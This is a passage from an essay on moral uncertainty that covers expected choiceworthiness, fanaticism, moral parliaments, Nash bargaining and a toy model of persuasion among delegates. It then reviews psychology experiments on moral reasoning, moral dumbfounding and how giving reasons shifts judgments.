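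The discount applies to the experience of being convinced, and less to anything the listener can check for herself. If a delegate points out that a plan counts the same benefit twice, the listener can check the plan, however clever the delegate is. But moral arguments usually have at least one premise, such as Sidgwick's about right acts, that the listener can judge only by her own sense of whether it is true, and the skill of the presentation affects that judgement.

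The discount is also open to abuse. A pluralist who decides that utilitarians could argue equally well for anything can set both probabilities at 0.9, and then no utilitarian argument will ever change her mind. It is sometimes reasonable to be unmoved by an argument. Herok remarks that Zeno's paradoxes, which purport to prove that nothing moves, don't make him any more inclined to believe it. But we have excellent independent evidence that things move, and nothing comparable for most disputed moral claims. The second probability should come from outside the debate, such as from how often able people have argued compellingly for moral views that later generations gave up. Rashdall's confidence in 1902 is a reason not to set it very low.

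## Formal models: extreme stakes, parliaments and persuasion

The listener in that calculation was working out what to believe. Philosophers who model moral uncertainty mostly take the credences as given and ask how to get from them to a decision. The danger they have studied most is fanaticism, in which a view with very low credence settles the decision. Some of their models block this quite well by fixing each view's power in advance, but that only helps as long as the delegates don't change their minds.

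### Expected choiceworthiness and fanaticism

The choiceworthiness of an option, on a given moral view, is how strong the reasons for choosing it would be if that view were true. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020), in *Moral Uncertainty*, defend a default rule that treats uncertainty about morality like uncertainty about the weather. For each option, you multiply its choiceworthiness on each view by your credence in that view and add up the results:

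expected choiceworthiness of A = c₁ × CW₁(A) + c₂ × CW₂(A) + … + cₙ × CWₙ(A)

Here c₁ is your credence in view 1 and CW₁(A) is the choiceworthiness of A on that view. You then choose the option with the highest total.

The rule is attractive because it takes stakes into account. In one of the book's examples, Susan must choose between three options and thinks the welfare of chimpanzees is as likely to matter as not. Option A is right if it doesn't matter and extremely wrong if it does, C is the reverse, and B is slightly wrong either way. B looks like the sensible choice, although Susan is certain that it is wrong. A rule based only on which option is most likely to be right would never select it. Another character, Sophie, is sure that she shouldn't eat a person but unsure whether a chicken is one. She also can't tell whether her doubt is about what chickens experience or about what makes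 something a person. It would be odd if she had to find out which before deciding how cautious to be.

But stakes can also count for too much. Suppose A is better than B by 10 units on a view you give credence 0.99, and B is better than A by 10,000 units on a view you give credence 0.01. Weighting by credence gives 0.99 × 10 = 9.9 in favour of A and 0.01 × 10,000 = 100 in favour of B. B wins, though you are 99% sure that it is the worse option. With these stakes, B would win if your credence in the second view were anything above about 0.1%.

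Extreme stakes favour the deontological view over the utilitarian one in the main example of *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism* (Szabo, Such and colleagues, 2023). A firefighting robot has time to deal with only one of two rooms. The room on the right contains a collapsed person. Four people live in the room on the left, and there is a 50% chance that they are at home. The utilitarian view rates going left at −1 and going right at −2, because the robot can expect to save two people on the left and only one on the right. The deontological view treats leaving a person in plain danger as a grave violation, and rates going left at −10,000 and going right at −1,000. Even with credence 0.99 in the utilitarian view, going left has a weighted score of −100.99 and going right −11.98, so the robot goes right. Szabo and colleagues add that utilitarians can produce extreme figures too,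 for instance when they consider effects on the very long-term future.

Szabo and colleagues also give what they believe is the first formal definition of fanaticism. A group of views is dominant if the final ranking of options is the same as it would be if only those views counted, and differs from the ranking the other views would have produced. A method of combining views is fanatical at level k if, whatever views and options you start with, you could add views with a total credence of at most k that would be dominant. The definition leaves out harmless cases, such as a view with 1% credence that breaks a tie between two evenly matched rivals. They prove that maximising expected choiceworthiness is fanatical at every level, however small.

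They propose two replacements, both borrowed from statistics. One is a trimmed mean, which ignores the most extreme scores for each option, up to a share k of the credence at each end, and averages the rest. This prevents fanaticism up to level k but not above it. The other is the median score, weighted by credence, which is never fanatical. But if one view has more than half the credence, the median ignores all the others, even if the difference between the options is trivial according to the majority view and catastrophic according to the rest. Susan would stop making the careful choice, B, as soon as her credence moved from 50% to 51%.

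Matters get worse if someone thinks that an act is absolutely wrong. In a case from MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord, Doug can save ten lives by telling a lie that mildly harms someone else. He is 99% sure of utilitarianism and has 1% credence in an absolutist view on which lying is never permissible. If we assign lying a value of minus infinity on that view, no number of lives can outweigh the lie. But Doug should also have some tiny credence in a view on which it is absolutely wrong to let the ten die. Now both options have an expected choiceworthiness of minus infinity, and if he also gives some credence to views on which either option is infinitely right, the sums are undefined. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord reply that decision theorists have the same trouble with factual uncertainty, for instance about whether going to church leads to an infinitely good heaven, and that whatever solves the problem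 there will probably solve it here. That may be right, but nobody has yet found a satisfactory solution to either problem.

### Putting different views on one scale

The 10 and the 10,000 in the example were made up. To add them together, we would need to know how many units on one view equal a unit on another, which philosophers call the problem of intertheoretic comparison. This is hard even for closely related views. Prioritarians are like utilitarians except that they give more weight to benefits for people who are worse off. Suppose they measure the value of a life by the square root of the years lived, and a drug would give nine more years to someone who has lived sixteen. The gain is 9 on the utilitarian view and √25 − √16 = 1 on the prioritarian one, which suggests an exchange rate of nine to one. For someone who has lived sixty-four years, the same calculation gives a rate of about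 16.5 to one, and neither rate is better justified than the other.

MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord believe that some comparisons between theories are still meaningful. They treat a theory with all its stakes multiplied by a thousand as a separate theory, which should get its own credence. This makes the question clearer, but the inflated versions will still dominate the sum unless your credence in them falls faster than their stakes rise.

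One response is to scale all views to the same range, so that the best available option scores 1 on every view and the worst scores 0. In the example with the 10 and the 10,000, A then gets 0.99 and B gets 0.01, and the fanatical view loses. But with only two options, this amounts to a vote weighted by credence, and the stakes have no effect. With more options, the scores keep some information about stakes, but that information depends on which other options are available.

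*A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty* (Greaves and Cotton-Barratt, 2019) shows how an option nobody would choose can change which option wins. In its example, Abdullah awards grants and is unsure whether to count the welfare of all animals or only that of humans. Cash transfers to poor communities score 10 on both views. A campaign for veganism scores 20 if all animals count and 0 if only humans do. Eradicating a disease locally scores 15 and 9. If Abdullah has equal credence in the two views and scales them to the same range, the disease project wins with 0.70, against 0.50 for each of the others. Then a fourth applicant proposes migraine research that would involve injecting rats with huge numbers of random chemicals, which scores −50 and 0. Nobody would fund it, but it stretches the range of the all-animals view, so the differences between the other three projects on that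 view shrink to a seventh of their previous size. The cash transfers now win, with about 0.93 against 0.91 for the disease project. Scaling by variance, which MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord prefer, produces the same switch. Someone who wanted to weaken the influence of concern for animals could therefore do it just by submitting a terrible proposal. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt note that Abdullah could avoid this by ignoring hopeless options when he sets the scale.

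Scaling requires each view to have numbers to scale, and some views have none. A utilitarian who thinks that saving one person for certain is exactly as good as a 50% chance of saving two is committed to saving two being twice as good. Philosophers can extract such numbers from any view that ranks gambles consistently enough. But MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord note that common-sense intuitions about gambles sometimes break the consistency rules, so theories designed to fit common sense closely may break them too. They also think that Kant's ethics probably provides only a ranking. On this reading, murder is worse than lying, and lying is worse than failing to help someone in need, but it makes no sense to ask whether the first gap is bigger than the second.

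A view that only ranks options can't enter the sum, however plausible it is. Even if you had half your credence in such a view, the formula would have no place for it. A view's form alone can therefore affect its influence before anyone starts to argue, and the views closest to common sense are most at risk of losing influence.

To combine rankings, MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord recommend a voting method called the Borda rule. In its simplest version, an option gets one point for every option a view ranks below it, weighted by your credence in that view. Suppose you have 35% credence in a view that ranks A above B above C, 34% in one that ranks B above C above A, and 31% in one that ranks C above B above A. B wins with 134 points, against 96 for C and 70 for A, even though the view you find most credible ranks A first. Under this rule, the common-sense delegate on the island would have as much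 influence as a utilitarian with the same credence. But she could not convey that one plan is monstrous and another merely third best. The result can also change if someone splits one option into two similar ones.

The way we represent a moral view can reverse the verdict, even when the view and our credences stay the same. If Doug treats the absolutist's prohibition as infinitely weighty, 1% credence in it is enough to stop him lying. If he treats it as a ranking and applies the Borda rule, lying gets 0.99 points and not lying gets 0.01, so lying wins.

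Views with widespread incomparability cause the opposite problem. Suppose you have 99.99% credence in utilitarianism and 0.01% in a view on which there is no fact about how one person's welfare compares with another's. You can save a hundred lives or cure one other person's headache. A natural way to include the second view is to consider every set of numbers consistent with it, and call one option better only if it has higher expected value on all of them. But one consistent set gives curing the headache a trillion points and saving the lives one point. Curing the headache has higher expected value on that set, so you get no verdict. The same will happen in almost every decision that helps some people at the expense of others. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord avoid this by rescaling each set to have the same variance as utilitarianism, after which saving the lives is better on all of them. So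 a view without these comparisons may prevent nearly every verdict or have hardly any effect, depending on a technical choice that few people would recognise as a moral one.

### How the parliament works

The moral parliament avoids these comparisons because the delegates never have to put their views on one scale. Kira has a hundred delegates: 40 for human welfare, 30 for vertebrates, 10 for all animals and 20 against pork. They negotiate over what she eats for dinner and then cast one vote each.

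The option with the most votes wins, but delegates believe that a lottery will decide, with each option's chance of winning equal to its share of the votes. Newberry and Ord call such a lottery proportional chances voting. Bostrom's sketch already contained this deception, which gives delegates a reason to compromise. Suppose Kira's delegates voted without negotiating, and those against pork, who have no objection to clams, joined the vertebrate delegates in voting for the linguine. The linguine would get 50 votes, the pork pie 40 and the curry 10. If the delegates knew that the most votes would win, the fifty would have no reason to listen to anyone else. But if they expect a lottery, they see a 40% chance of pork, which all of them strongly oppose. The forty who want the pie see a 60% chance of losing, and the ten who care about clams see a 90% chance of something they think is wrong. Everyone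 therefore has a reason to look for a dish that nobody minds much. Because no lottery is actually held, Kira also avoids the risk of one picking a dish that nearly all her delegates reject.

Some other rules would lead Kira to a different dish. If she followed the single view she finds most credible, she would eat the pie. If she chose the dish most likely to be permissible, she would have the linguine, which has a 50% chance of being permissible. Newberry and Ord think that maximising expected choiceworthiness would probably lead to the curry, as the parliament does. They reach the parliament's verdict by judging what the delegates would plausibly do. They don't say what the forty delegates would get for giving up their pie, though presumably it would be support on some other motion or a better curry.

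An early objection to the deception was that it can stop a majority from protecting itself. Suppose 11 delegates want option X and the other 89 think X would be terrible, but the 89 are split over nine alternatives that they would all accept. They expect a lottery, so they think X has an 11% chance however they divide their votes, and unless they can make a deal with the 11, they have no reason to coordinate. If each votes for a favourite and no alternative gets more than 10 votes, X wins with 11. This might matter for the worry about systematic theories, although nobody seems to have drawn the connection. Delegates with an explicit principle will tend to agree on what to do, while delegates for various intuitive outlooks might all agree that a plan is horrible and still recommend nine different alternatives.

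Claiming higher stakes doesn't get a theory more seats, and it doesn't help its delegates negotiate either. A delegate accepts a trade if she gains more on one issue than she loses on another, measured on her own scale. For example, she would accept losing 3 units on dinner to gain 5 on charity. If all her stakes were multiplied by a thousand, she would lose 3,000 and gain 5,000, so she would still accept the same trades. She can show that an issue matters to her, but only by giving up something else. In Bostrom's example, a person with 10% credence in utilitarianism and 90% in egoism might give some income to reducing the risk of human extinction and otherwise live selfishly.

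### The price of protection

A parliament that treats each decision separately can make a series of choices that every view regards as worse than some other series. For example, the delegates for one view could benefit from giving way on an early vote that hardly matters to them in return for support on a later one that matters a great deal, but they can't make this deal if the parliament doesn't consider the two votes together. Newberry and Ord accept that the problem disappears only if the delegates settle every decision of a lifetime in one negotiation, which would be impractical.

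Newberry and Ord also doubt that any method can avoid fanaticism without a serious drawback. Their reason is a trilemma that Nick Beckstead set out for factual uncertainty. Most people would swap a guaranteed benefit for one that is far larger but 1% less likely. After about 460 swaps like this, you have a 1% chance of something unimaginably good, and further swaps make the chance as small as you like. If every swap is an improvement and improvements add up, you must prefer this tiny chance to the original guarantee, which is reckless. If you refuse a swap at some point, you are being timid, because you have turned down an enormous gain to avoid a slightly greater risk. The third option is to accept every swap and still prefer the starting point to the end, which makes your preferences circular. The parliament's verdicts can also be circular, and Newberry and Ord think this is almost unavoidable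 if a method is to avoid fanaticism.

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt studied a more precise relative of the parliament, based on a standard solution to bargaining problems by the mathematician John Nash. They treat each moral view as a player who gets something if the players agree and something worse if they don't. With two views, the solution is the option that maximises

(u₁ − d₁)^p₁ × (u₂ − d₂)^p₂

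where u₁ is the option's value on view 1, d₁ is the value on that view of a breakdown in the talks, and p₁ is the credence in it. Inflating one view's stakes has no effect, because this multiplies the result for every option by the same amount. Take the case in which A is better by 10 on the 99% view and B by 10,000 on the 1% view, and suppose that a breakdown would leave each view with its own worst outcome. The solution is then a lottery with a 99% chance of A. The 10,000 has dropped out.

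But bargaining doesn't always prevent fanaticism. A party that would suffer badly from a breakdown is in a weak position and may have to concede almost everything. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt derive the exact condition under which a view with very low credence determines the outcome. With the same figures, if a breakdown would be just as good as A on the 1% view, B wins outright once a breakdown is more than 990 units worse than B on the 99% view. It is unclear whether this would happen in practice, because moral views don't really negotiate, so nothing settles what a breakdown would mean. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt call their approach only "somewhat more resistant to fanaticism".

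Greaves and Cotton-Barratt found other problems too. Jenny is evenly split between utilitarianism and common-sense morality, and has two decisions to make. One is whether to kill one person or let two die, which matters enormously on the common-sense view and only slightly on the utilitarian one. The other is whether to spend a million dollars on homeless people or on reducing the risk of extinction, which matters enormously on the utilitarian view and only slightly on the common-sense one. If she takes the decisions separately, the bargaining solution is to toss a coin for each. If she takes them together, it is to refuse to kill and give the money to reducing extinction risk, which scores 9 out of 10 on both views. But what she should do shouldn't depend on whether she takes the decisions separately or together. The method also handles compromise oddly. For someone torn between helping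 the poor and helping animals, it can recommend dividing the money between them, but it ranks giving everything to one of them at random just as highly. They tentatively conclude that some version of expected choiceworthiness is better, and that fanaticism is the most plausible reason to disagree.

### When delegates change their minds

Both the parliament and the bargaining model protect against claims of extreme stakes because credences set each view's power, and negotiation changes neither those credences nor what the players value. Credences and values don't stay fixed when real people discuss a decision, and they wouldn't if AI delegates argued before voting. Discussion might change factual beliefs, the options considered, the delegates' allegiance, and the credences that determine each view's share of seats. This distinction between bargaining and persuasion is inferred from the models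 rather than stated in the papers, but it matters a good deal for the worry that systematic theories have an unfair advantage.

Suppose that one of Kira's delegates discovers that the curry contains shrimp paste. The delegates who represent all animals now oppose it and will want to negotiate again. Their factual beliefs have changed, but their seats and values haven't. Now suppose someone proposes a mushroom pie, which Kira would enjoy almost as much as the pork. This could completely change the result, because all the delegates might find the pie acceptable by their own values. A delegate who is good at thinking of options has some advantage, since she can propose the compromise that suits her best, but the other delegates must still judge it good enough by their own values.

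A change of allegiance is different. Suppose a delegate for human welfare hears a clever argument about pigs and comes to believe that vertebrates count as well. Kira gave her a seat to represent a view in which Kira has 40% credence, but the delegate now votes for a different one. If nine others do the same, the parliament will act as if Kira had 30% credence in human welfare and 40% in vertebrate welfare, although Kira hasn't changed her mind.

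Kira might also listen to the debate and revise her credences, which would change the allocation of seats in the next parliament. This is fine if she has learned something. But unless she gives less weight to arguments that the delegates could easily have produced even if their theories were false, the more articulate delegates will gain seats they don't deserve.

*Accounting for Context* (Szabo and Modgil, 2025) describes a formal model in which credences change, but not through argument. In one example, a firefighting robot is sent to a burning hospital in a country under blockade. One room contains a patient and the other a stock of insulin that dozens of people may need. Whether the insulin is worth more than the patient depends on how long the blockade lasts, which a small robot with little time can't predict well. Szabo and Modgil therefore reduce the credence in utilitarianism when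 the robot evaluates the insulin room, but not when it evaluates the patient's room. This seems reasonable, but it has the strange consequence that an option can lose even though it is better on every view.

Suppose option A scores 10 on view 1 and 2 on view 2, while B scores 9 and 1, so A is better on both. If the credence in view 1 is 0.1 for A but 0.5 for B, then A gets 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.8 and B gets 0.5 × 9 + 0.5 × 1 = 5. Szabo and Modgil compare this kind of reversal to Simpson's paradox, in which a trend that holds within every group reverses when the groups are combined, and think it shows the limits of methods that ignore context. It also means that whoever sets the credences has a lot of power over the result. In Szabo and Modgil's own example, this power counts against the utilitarian view, because utilitarians depend on predictions that may be unreliable. A delegate for common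 sense could use the same argument, which is one of the few she can make without a theory of her own.

### A toy model of persuasion

A simple model shows what might happen if delegates can change sides. All the figures are invented, and the model is only an illustration. Suppose that in each round of debate, delegates for systematic theories convert 5% of the other delegates, and the others convert 2% of the systematic side. If s is the systematic side's share of the parliament, its share after the next round is

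s + 0.05 × (1 − s) − 0.02 × s = 0.05 + 0.93 × s

If the systematic side begins with 30%, it has 32.9% after one round and 35.6% after two. It has 49.9% after nine rounds and passes half in the tenth, with 51.4%. Each gain is smaller than the last, because there are fewer people left to convert and more who might convert back. The share settles where gains and losses are equal, at 0.05 / 0.07 = 5/7, or about 71%.

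This happens wherever the parliament starts. The systematic side shrinks to 71% if it begins with 90%, and grows to 71% if it begins with nothing. Each round removes 7% of the remaining distance, so about half of the original difference is gone after ten rounds. If one person has 30% credence in systematic theories and another has 60%, their parliaments start 30 seats apart, are about 15 apart after ten rounds, and eventually become identical. The final result depends only on the two rates of conversion, not on the credences that were supposed to determine each view's power.

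The model assumes that delegates may convert even when nobody on the other side is present, as someone might after reading a book. If they convert only when they meet an opponent, the number of conversions depends on how often the two sides meet, and the systematic share s grows by 0.03 × s × (1 − s) per round. Growth is then slower at first, taking nearly thirty rounds to go from 30% to over half and about a hundred to reach 90%. But the share no longer levels off below 100%. The side with the higher conversion rate eventually wins over every delegate, even if it starts with only one in a hundred.

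The exact numbers deserve little weight, because real delegates don't convert at a constant rate. The easily persuaded convert first, and arguments lose force with repetition. A committee that meets for an afternoon may have only two rounds, in which case the systematic side gains less than six percentage points. The systematic side might also deserve some of its higher conversion rate. For instance, if both rates would be 2% with equally skilful advocates, the parliament would settle at 50%, and 21 of the systematic side's 71 percentage points would come from skill. Nobody knows the real rates, but the model shows that a small difference in persuasiveness can matter more than a large difference in credence if the debate goes on long enough.

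### Claimed stakes and ease of argument

A view can therefore gain undue influence because its stakes are enormous or because its delegates are persuasive. Having something explicit to say helps in both cases. Claiming extreme stakes requires a number or an absolute prohibition, and a pluralist who thinks that the brother's hunger matters "quite a lot" has neither. Both advantages also help a view whether or not it is true, and they are hard to correct for because nobody has an agreed way to compare stakes across moral views or knows how convincing a delegate would have been if she were wrong.

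Influence gained through high stakes is easier to notice than influence gained through persuasion. A view with 1% credence can decide the matter through its stakes without convincing anyone, and anyone who checks the sum can see that it has overruled the other 99%. When persuasion decides, the tally looks like ordinary agreement, and the people who changed their minds will usually say they had good reasons. The two routes can also favor different views. An absolutist with poor arguments can dominate a sum but may never win over a parliament. A moderate utilitarian who claims only ordinary stakes gains nothing from their size, but may gain a lot from debate.

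The safeguards against extreme stakes don't protect against persuasion, and can make its effects more abrupt. Under the median rule that Szabo and colleagues propose, a view with 49% of the credence may have no influence, while one with 51% has all of it, so a delegate whose view is just short of half needs to convert very few people. Their trimmed mean has a similar threshold at a lower credence. Suppose it ignores extreme scores with up to 10% of the credence, and that one view prefers the first of two options by 10 while the other prefers the second by 10,000. At 10% credence, the high-stakes view has no effect. If a good argument raises this to 11%, the rule no longer trims the view, and its option wins by 1,100 to 8.9.

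High stakes and persuasion can combine, because high stakes reduce how much persuasion a delegate needs. If you maximise expected choiceworthiness, a delegate for a view with ordinary stakes must convince you that it is about as likely as its rival, but a delegate for a view with stakes a thousand times as high need only raise your credence to 0.1%. Almost any competent argument could do that, and it seems unreasonable to insist that your credence is lower.

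A parliament with fixed seats is safer, since a view with 0.1% credence gets only a tenth of a delegate. But delegates can also use high stakes as an argument. A delegate for the welfare of all animals might tell the forty delegates who care only about humans that they could be wrong, that billions of shrimp would then be suffering, and that even a small chance of this matters more than a slightly better meal. Any delegate who finds this convincing will vote as if she were maximising expected choiceworthiness. The high-stakes view then gets her vote as well as its own delegate's, although she still thinks it is probably false and Kira never gave it another seat.

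## Experiments on individuals who must give reasons

In the toy model of persuasion, delegates for systematic theories win more converts by assumption. One possible explanation for why they would is that people can state some of their moral principles more easily than others, and that having to give reasons moves them towards the ones they can state. Psychologists have tested these two claims separately, mostly on people who answer alone. The evidence for the first is fairly good, but the evidence for the second is patchy, and the clearest of it comes from experiments in which people judged strawberry jams and posters rather than moral questions.

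### Principles people use but cannot state

An experimenter has to know that someone uses a principle before testing whether she can state it. Cushman, Young and Hauser (2006), in *The Role of Conscious Reasoning and Intuition in Moral Judgment*, tested for this with pairs of stories that differ in one respect. Evan pulls a lever that drops a man off a footbridge in front of a runaway boxcar, slowing it and saving five people further along the track. Frank pushes the man off with his hands. Jeff fails to pull a lever that would have stopped the man from falling. Dennis pulls a lever that diverts the boxcar onto a side track and also drops a man in its path there, so the death is a side effect that does nothing to save the five. Someone who judges Frank more harshly than Evan is presumably responding to the physical contact.

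Cushman and colleagues analysed the answers of 332 visitors to a website, a quarter of whom had studied some moral philosophy. Each visitor rated 32 stories on a scale from 1 (forbidden) to 7 (obligatory). The stories made up eighteen pairs, six for each of three principles, plus two controls. In seventeen of the eighteen pairs, the average ratings differed significantly in the direction the principle predicts, though usually by less than one point. The experimenters then showed people up to five pairs on which their own ratings had followed a principle, reminded them which story they had found more permissible, and asked why. They counted an answer as sufficient if it named a factual difference between the stories that could account for the ratings. The percentages below are shares of the 526 usable answers, not of people.

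| Principle | Sufficient reason | Unsure how to justify it | Denied any moral difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm by acting is worse than harm by failing to act | 81% | 5% | 2% |
| Harm through physical contact is worse than harm without it | 60% | 4% | 13% |
| Harm as a means is worse than harm as a side effect | 32% | 22% | 17% |

People also made excuses, saying that they had clicked the wrong button or had assumed something the story ruled out. They did this in about three in ten answers on the contact and means pairs, compared with one in ten on the action pairs. The same stories often appeared in more than one kind of pair, so Cushman and colleagues concluded that people invented some of these excuses because they couldn't explain their own ratings.

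This is good evidence that moral principles differ in how easily ordinary people can state them, but it supports step 1 of the argument only in part. All three principles belong to common-sense morality, and the experimenters didn't test how well people can state that five deaths are worse than one, which presumably almost everybody can do. The test was also lenient, since it counted "he pushed him" as a sufficient reason. Cushman and colleagues point out that people might have nothing to say if asked a different question, namely why a harmful action is worse than a harmful omission. Delegates get asked that kind of question all the time, so even the 81% probably overstates how often they could give a sufficient reason.

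However, philosophers have debated the principle about means and side effects for centuries, as the doctrine of double effect. Cushman and Greene (2011) note that people's judgments can agree with prominent philosophical or legal principles that they aren't explicitly aware of. A delegate who had read the philosophers could state the doctrine in one sentence, and an AI model trained on their books certainly could. So this kind of inarticulacy comes from gaps in the speaker's reading rather than from the principle itself.

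The risk of this remedy is that the delegate may state the wrong principle. *The psychology of moral reasoning* (Bucciarelli, Khemlani and Johnson-Laird, 2008) cites a study of the trolley cases in which 90% of people would permit a bystander to divert the trolley, but only 10% would permit him to push a man off the footbridge. Some psychologists attribute the contrast to whether the harm is a means or a side effect. Others attribute it to how directly the bystander causes the harm, where he intervenes in the chain of events, or whether he breaches a social contract. Since specialists disagree about what explains even such a lopsided verdict, a common-sense delegate who adopts one of these principles may end up defending verdicts that the people she represents would reject.

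A view can also lose support when people identify the principle behind it. People could usually name the contact principle, but quite a few then declined to endorse it. One participant admitted to having been fooled because pulling a line had seemed more passive than pushing a man, and added that the view was now hard to justify. Cushman and colleagues think that people judged by intuition, worked out afterwards what had moved them, and decided that it was morally irrelevant. That might well be progress, but a delegate who watches her colleagues do this will see them give up a part of common sense that nobody has argued against.

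### Moral dumbfounding

In the study by Cushman and colleagues, most answers on the pairs about means and side effects gave no sufficient reason, although people's ratings showed that some feature of the stories had influenced them. In 2000, the psychologist Jonathan Haidt, with Fredrik Björklund and Scott Murphy, had described a more extreme condition called moral dumbfounding, in which people are puzzled but stubbornly keep a moral judgment without reasons to support it. In their best-known story, Julie and Mark, a brother and sister, have sex once while on holiday. They use two forms of contraception, enjoy it, keep it secret and feel closer afterwards. An interviewer asked students whether this was OK and then challenged their answers. He reminded them of the contraception when they mentioned birth defects, and of the lack of emotional damage when they mentioned that. Many ended up saying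 that they couldn't explain it but just knew it was wrong.

This became one of the most famous findings in moral psychology despite little evidence. The doctoral thesis *Moral Dumbfounding and Moral Judgement* (2018) points out that direct support came from that single study, which had about thirty participants and was never peer reviewed. Royzman, Kim and Leeman (2015), in *The curious tale of Julie and Mark*, report that 20% of the students approved at the start and 32% at the end, a difference of about four people. The other two-thirds still disapproved after losing the argument.

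This result supports step 1 of the worry about delegates, since the students held a moral view but couldn't give their grounds for it. But it counts against step 2, on which influence follows argument, because the interviewer had an answer to everything they said and persuaded hardly anyone. A parliament of such people would resist good arguments as well as clever utilitarian ones.

Royzman and colleagues doubted that the students had lacked reasons. They gave the story to 24 students and asked how believable its details were, from 0 to 100. These students readily believed that the siblings would keep the secret (83 on average), but not that the relationship would be unharmed (25) or that there would be no bad consequences for the siblings or those close to them (20). Someone who thinks the story is unrealistic has a good reason to object, whatever the interviewer stipulates.

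They then repeated the interview with 28 students, of whom 21 disapproved. The interviewer told nineteen of these that the siblings had no regrets and had taken every precaution, so no harm had occurred or would occur. None of the nineteen changed their verdict, but seventeen withdrew at least one reason. Disapproving students endorsed an average of about two reasons from a list of five kinds of harm before the challenge, and about 0.3 afterwards. Thirteen then accepted the statement that they had no strong reason and just felt it was wrong. But when the interviewer asked what they believed, all 21 still expected bad consequences. Most of the students who had said that incest breaks a moral rule also went on to say they had no strong reason, although assurances about harm don't answer that objection. When the interviewer pointed out the inconsistency, most said they had felt pressured or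 had thought they were supposed to answer as if no harm were possible.

In a final study of 53 students, Royzman and colleagues looked for people who had no reason left for their judgment. Fourteen students accepted that the siblings came to no harm and agreed that breaking a moral norm for fun is wrong only if it harms someone. Four of the fourteen had nevertheless said that the act was not OK. In interviews, one said he had only been reporting what society thinks, and two resolved the inconsistency by revising one of their answers, which left one of the 53 students dumbfounded.

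The figure depends on a broad definition of a reason. Royzman and colleagues count "incest is fundamentally wrong" as a reason because it applies a general rule to a case, whereas Haidt treated such remarks as a sign that the speaker had no reasons. They also concede that people may infer harm from wrongness, so participants may have expected some of the damage to the siblings because they already disapproved, rather than the other way round. But they make a strong case that people who fall silent in an argument often still have something to say.

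Uhlmann and Zhu found that people were less likely to be dumbfounded when justifying their judgment of someone who did something harmless but offensive than when justifying their judgment of the act itself. So a common-sense delegate who can't say what is wrong with a plan may do better if someone asks her what kind of people would adopt it.

The second of Royzman's studies comes closest to what might go wrong among delegates, though the paper doesn't make that connection. The interviewer won the argument because the students politely went along with the idea that only harm counted, and stopped mentioning other considerations they still believed in. In a secret ballot he would have gained nothing, since no one he interviewed changed their verdict. But the students' side would lose if a chair summed up by listing the objections nobody had answered, or if an AI system read the transcript and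 decided which side had the better reasons.

### Jam, courses and posters

None of this shows that giving reasons changes what people think, but Timothy Wilson and his colleagues studied that question directly, starting with matters of taste. In their theory, people often don't know why they like something. When asked, they give whatever reasons come to mind easily and sound plausible, and then adopt the attitude those reasons imply. A woman who likes a Monet may notice, when she tries to explain why, that it shows a haystack and that haystacks are dull.

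Wilson and Schooler (1991), in *Thinking too much*, had 49 students taste strawberry jams and compared their preferences with experts' ratings. Students who first analysed why they liked or disliked each jam agreed much less with the experts (average correlation 0.11) than students who didn't (0.55). In a second study, 243 students considered which courses to take. Some analysed their reasons, and others rated every feature of every course. Both groups' choices matched expert opinion, measured by other students' course evaluations, less well than the choices of students who did neither. Analysing reasons seems to have drawn attention to the wrong features, while rating everything seems to have made the courses look more alike.

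One obvious objection is that a person who prefers the experts' least favourite jam has made no mistake. Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993), in *Introspecting About Reasons Can Reduce Post-Choice Satisfaction*, therefore let people judge their own choices later. They showed 43 women two art posters, a Monet and a Van Gogh, and three humorous ones, such as a cat on a rope with the caption "Gimme a Break". About half wrote down why they liked or disliked each poster, and the rest answered questions about their studies. Each woman then chose a poster to take home, unobserved. Of the women who hadn't given reasons, 20 of 21 took an art poster, compared with 14 of the 22 who had. When an experimenter telephoned about three and a half weeks later, the women who had given reasons were, on average, less satisfied with their posters than the others.

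The women's written reasons fit the theory. They gave about twice as many reasons for liking the humorous posters as for disliking them, but almost as many for disliking the art posters as for liking them. Apparently it is easier to say what is good about a picture of a cat on a rope than about one of water lilies. The attitude implied by a woman's reasons also closely matched her later ratings, with an average correlation of 0.93. Giving reasons seemed to affect the ratings only of women who had taken few art courses, though the groups were too small for a firm conclusion. The least satisfied women were those who had given reasons and then picked a humorous poster, but the experimenter reached only six of them, which is also too few for a firm conclusion.

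These studies are small and date from the early 1990s, so they should be read with some caution, especially since the related claim that distraction improves complex choices did badly in a large replication. Wilson and colleagues themselves expected no such effect for a can opener, because the reasons people can give for liking one are roughly their actual reasons. They also thought that some feelings, such as racial prejudice, should be disrupted.

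### From taste to morals

The mechanism could work on moral judgments in the same way. Suppose a castaway on the desert island has no theory, but in effect gives equal weight to survival and to people's obligations to one another. She gives extra rations for the fishers 9 out of 10 for survival and 3 for obligations, and gives equal shares 6 and 7. Equal shares win by 6.5 to 6. Then someone asks for her reasons. She can talk about survival at length but about obligations only haltingly, so survival comes to seem more important, and its weight rises from 0.5 to 0.7. Extra rations now win by 7.2 to 6.3, although nobody has told her anything new or argued with her. The figures are invented, but Wilson and colleagues think this kind of change in weights occurred with the posters.

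Some evidence suggests that the effect extends beyond taste. In an earlier study by Wilson, Dolores Kraft and Dana Dunn, people who knew little about politics changed their political attitudes after analysing their reasons, while knowledgeable people did not. If morals resemble politics in this respect, delegates with practice in thinking about a subject should be less susceptible to this effect. Professional delegates for common sense might then keep their views, while ordinary citizens new to the question would be more likely to change theirs.

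The experiments support the idea that easily stated considerations gain weight, but it takes a further argument to show that systematic theories favour these considerations. The humorous posters weren't backed by a theory of art. A castaway who gives her reasons may find it easier to tell the story of the hungry brother than to explain a calculation of who will be alive in three months, in which case giving reasons would move her away from utilitarianism.

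The measures of a good choice don't apply to moral questions either. There are no expert tasters, and later satisfaction is a poor substitute, because a man who reports his brother to the police may regret it for the rest of his life and still have done the right thing.

### Arguments that change moral judgments

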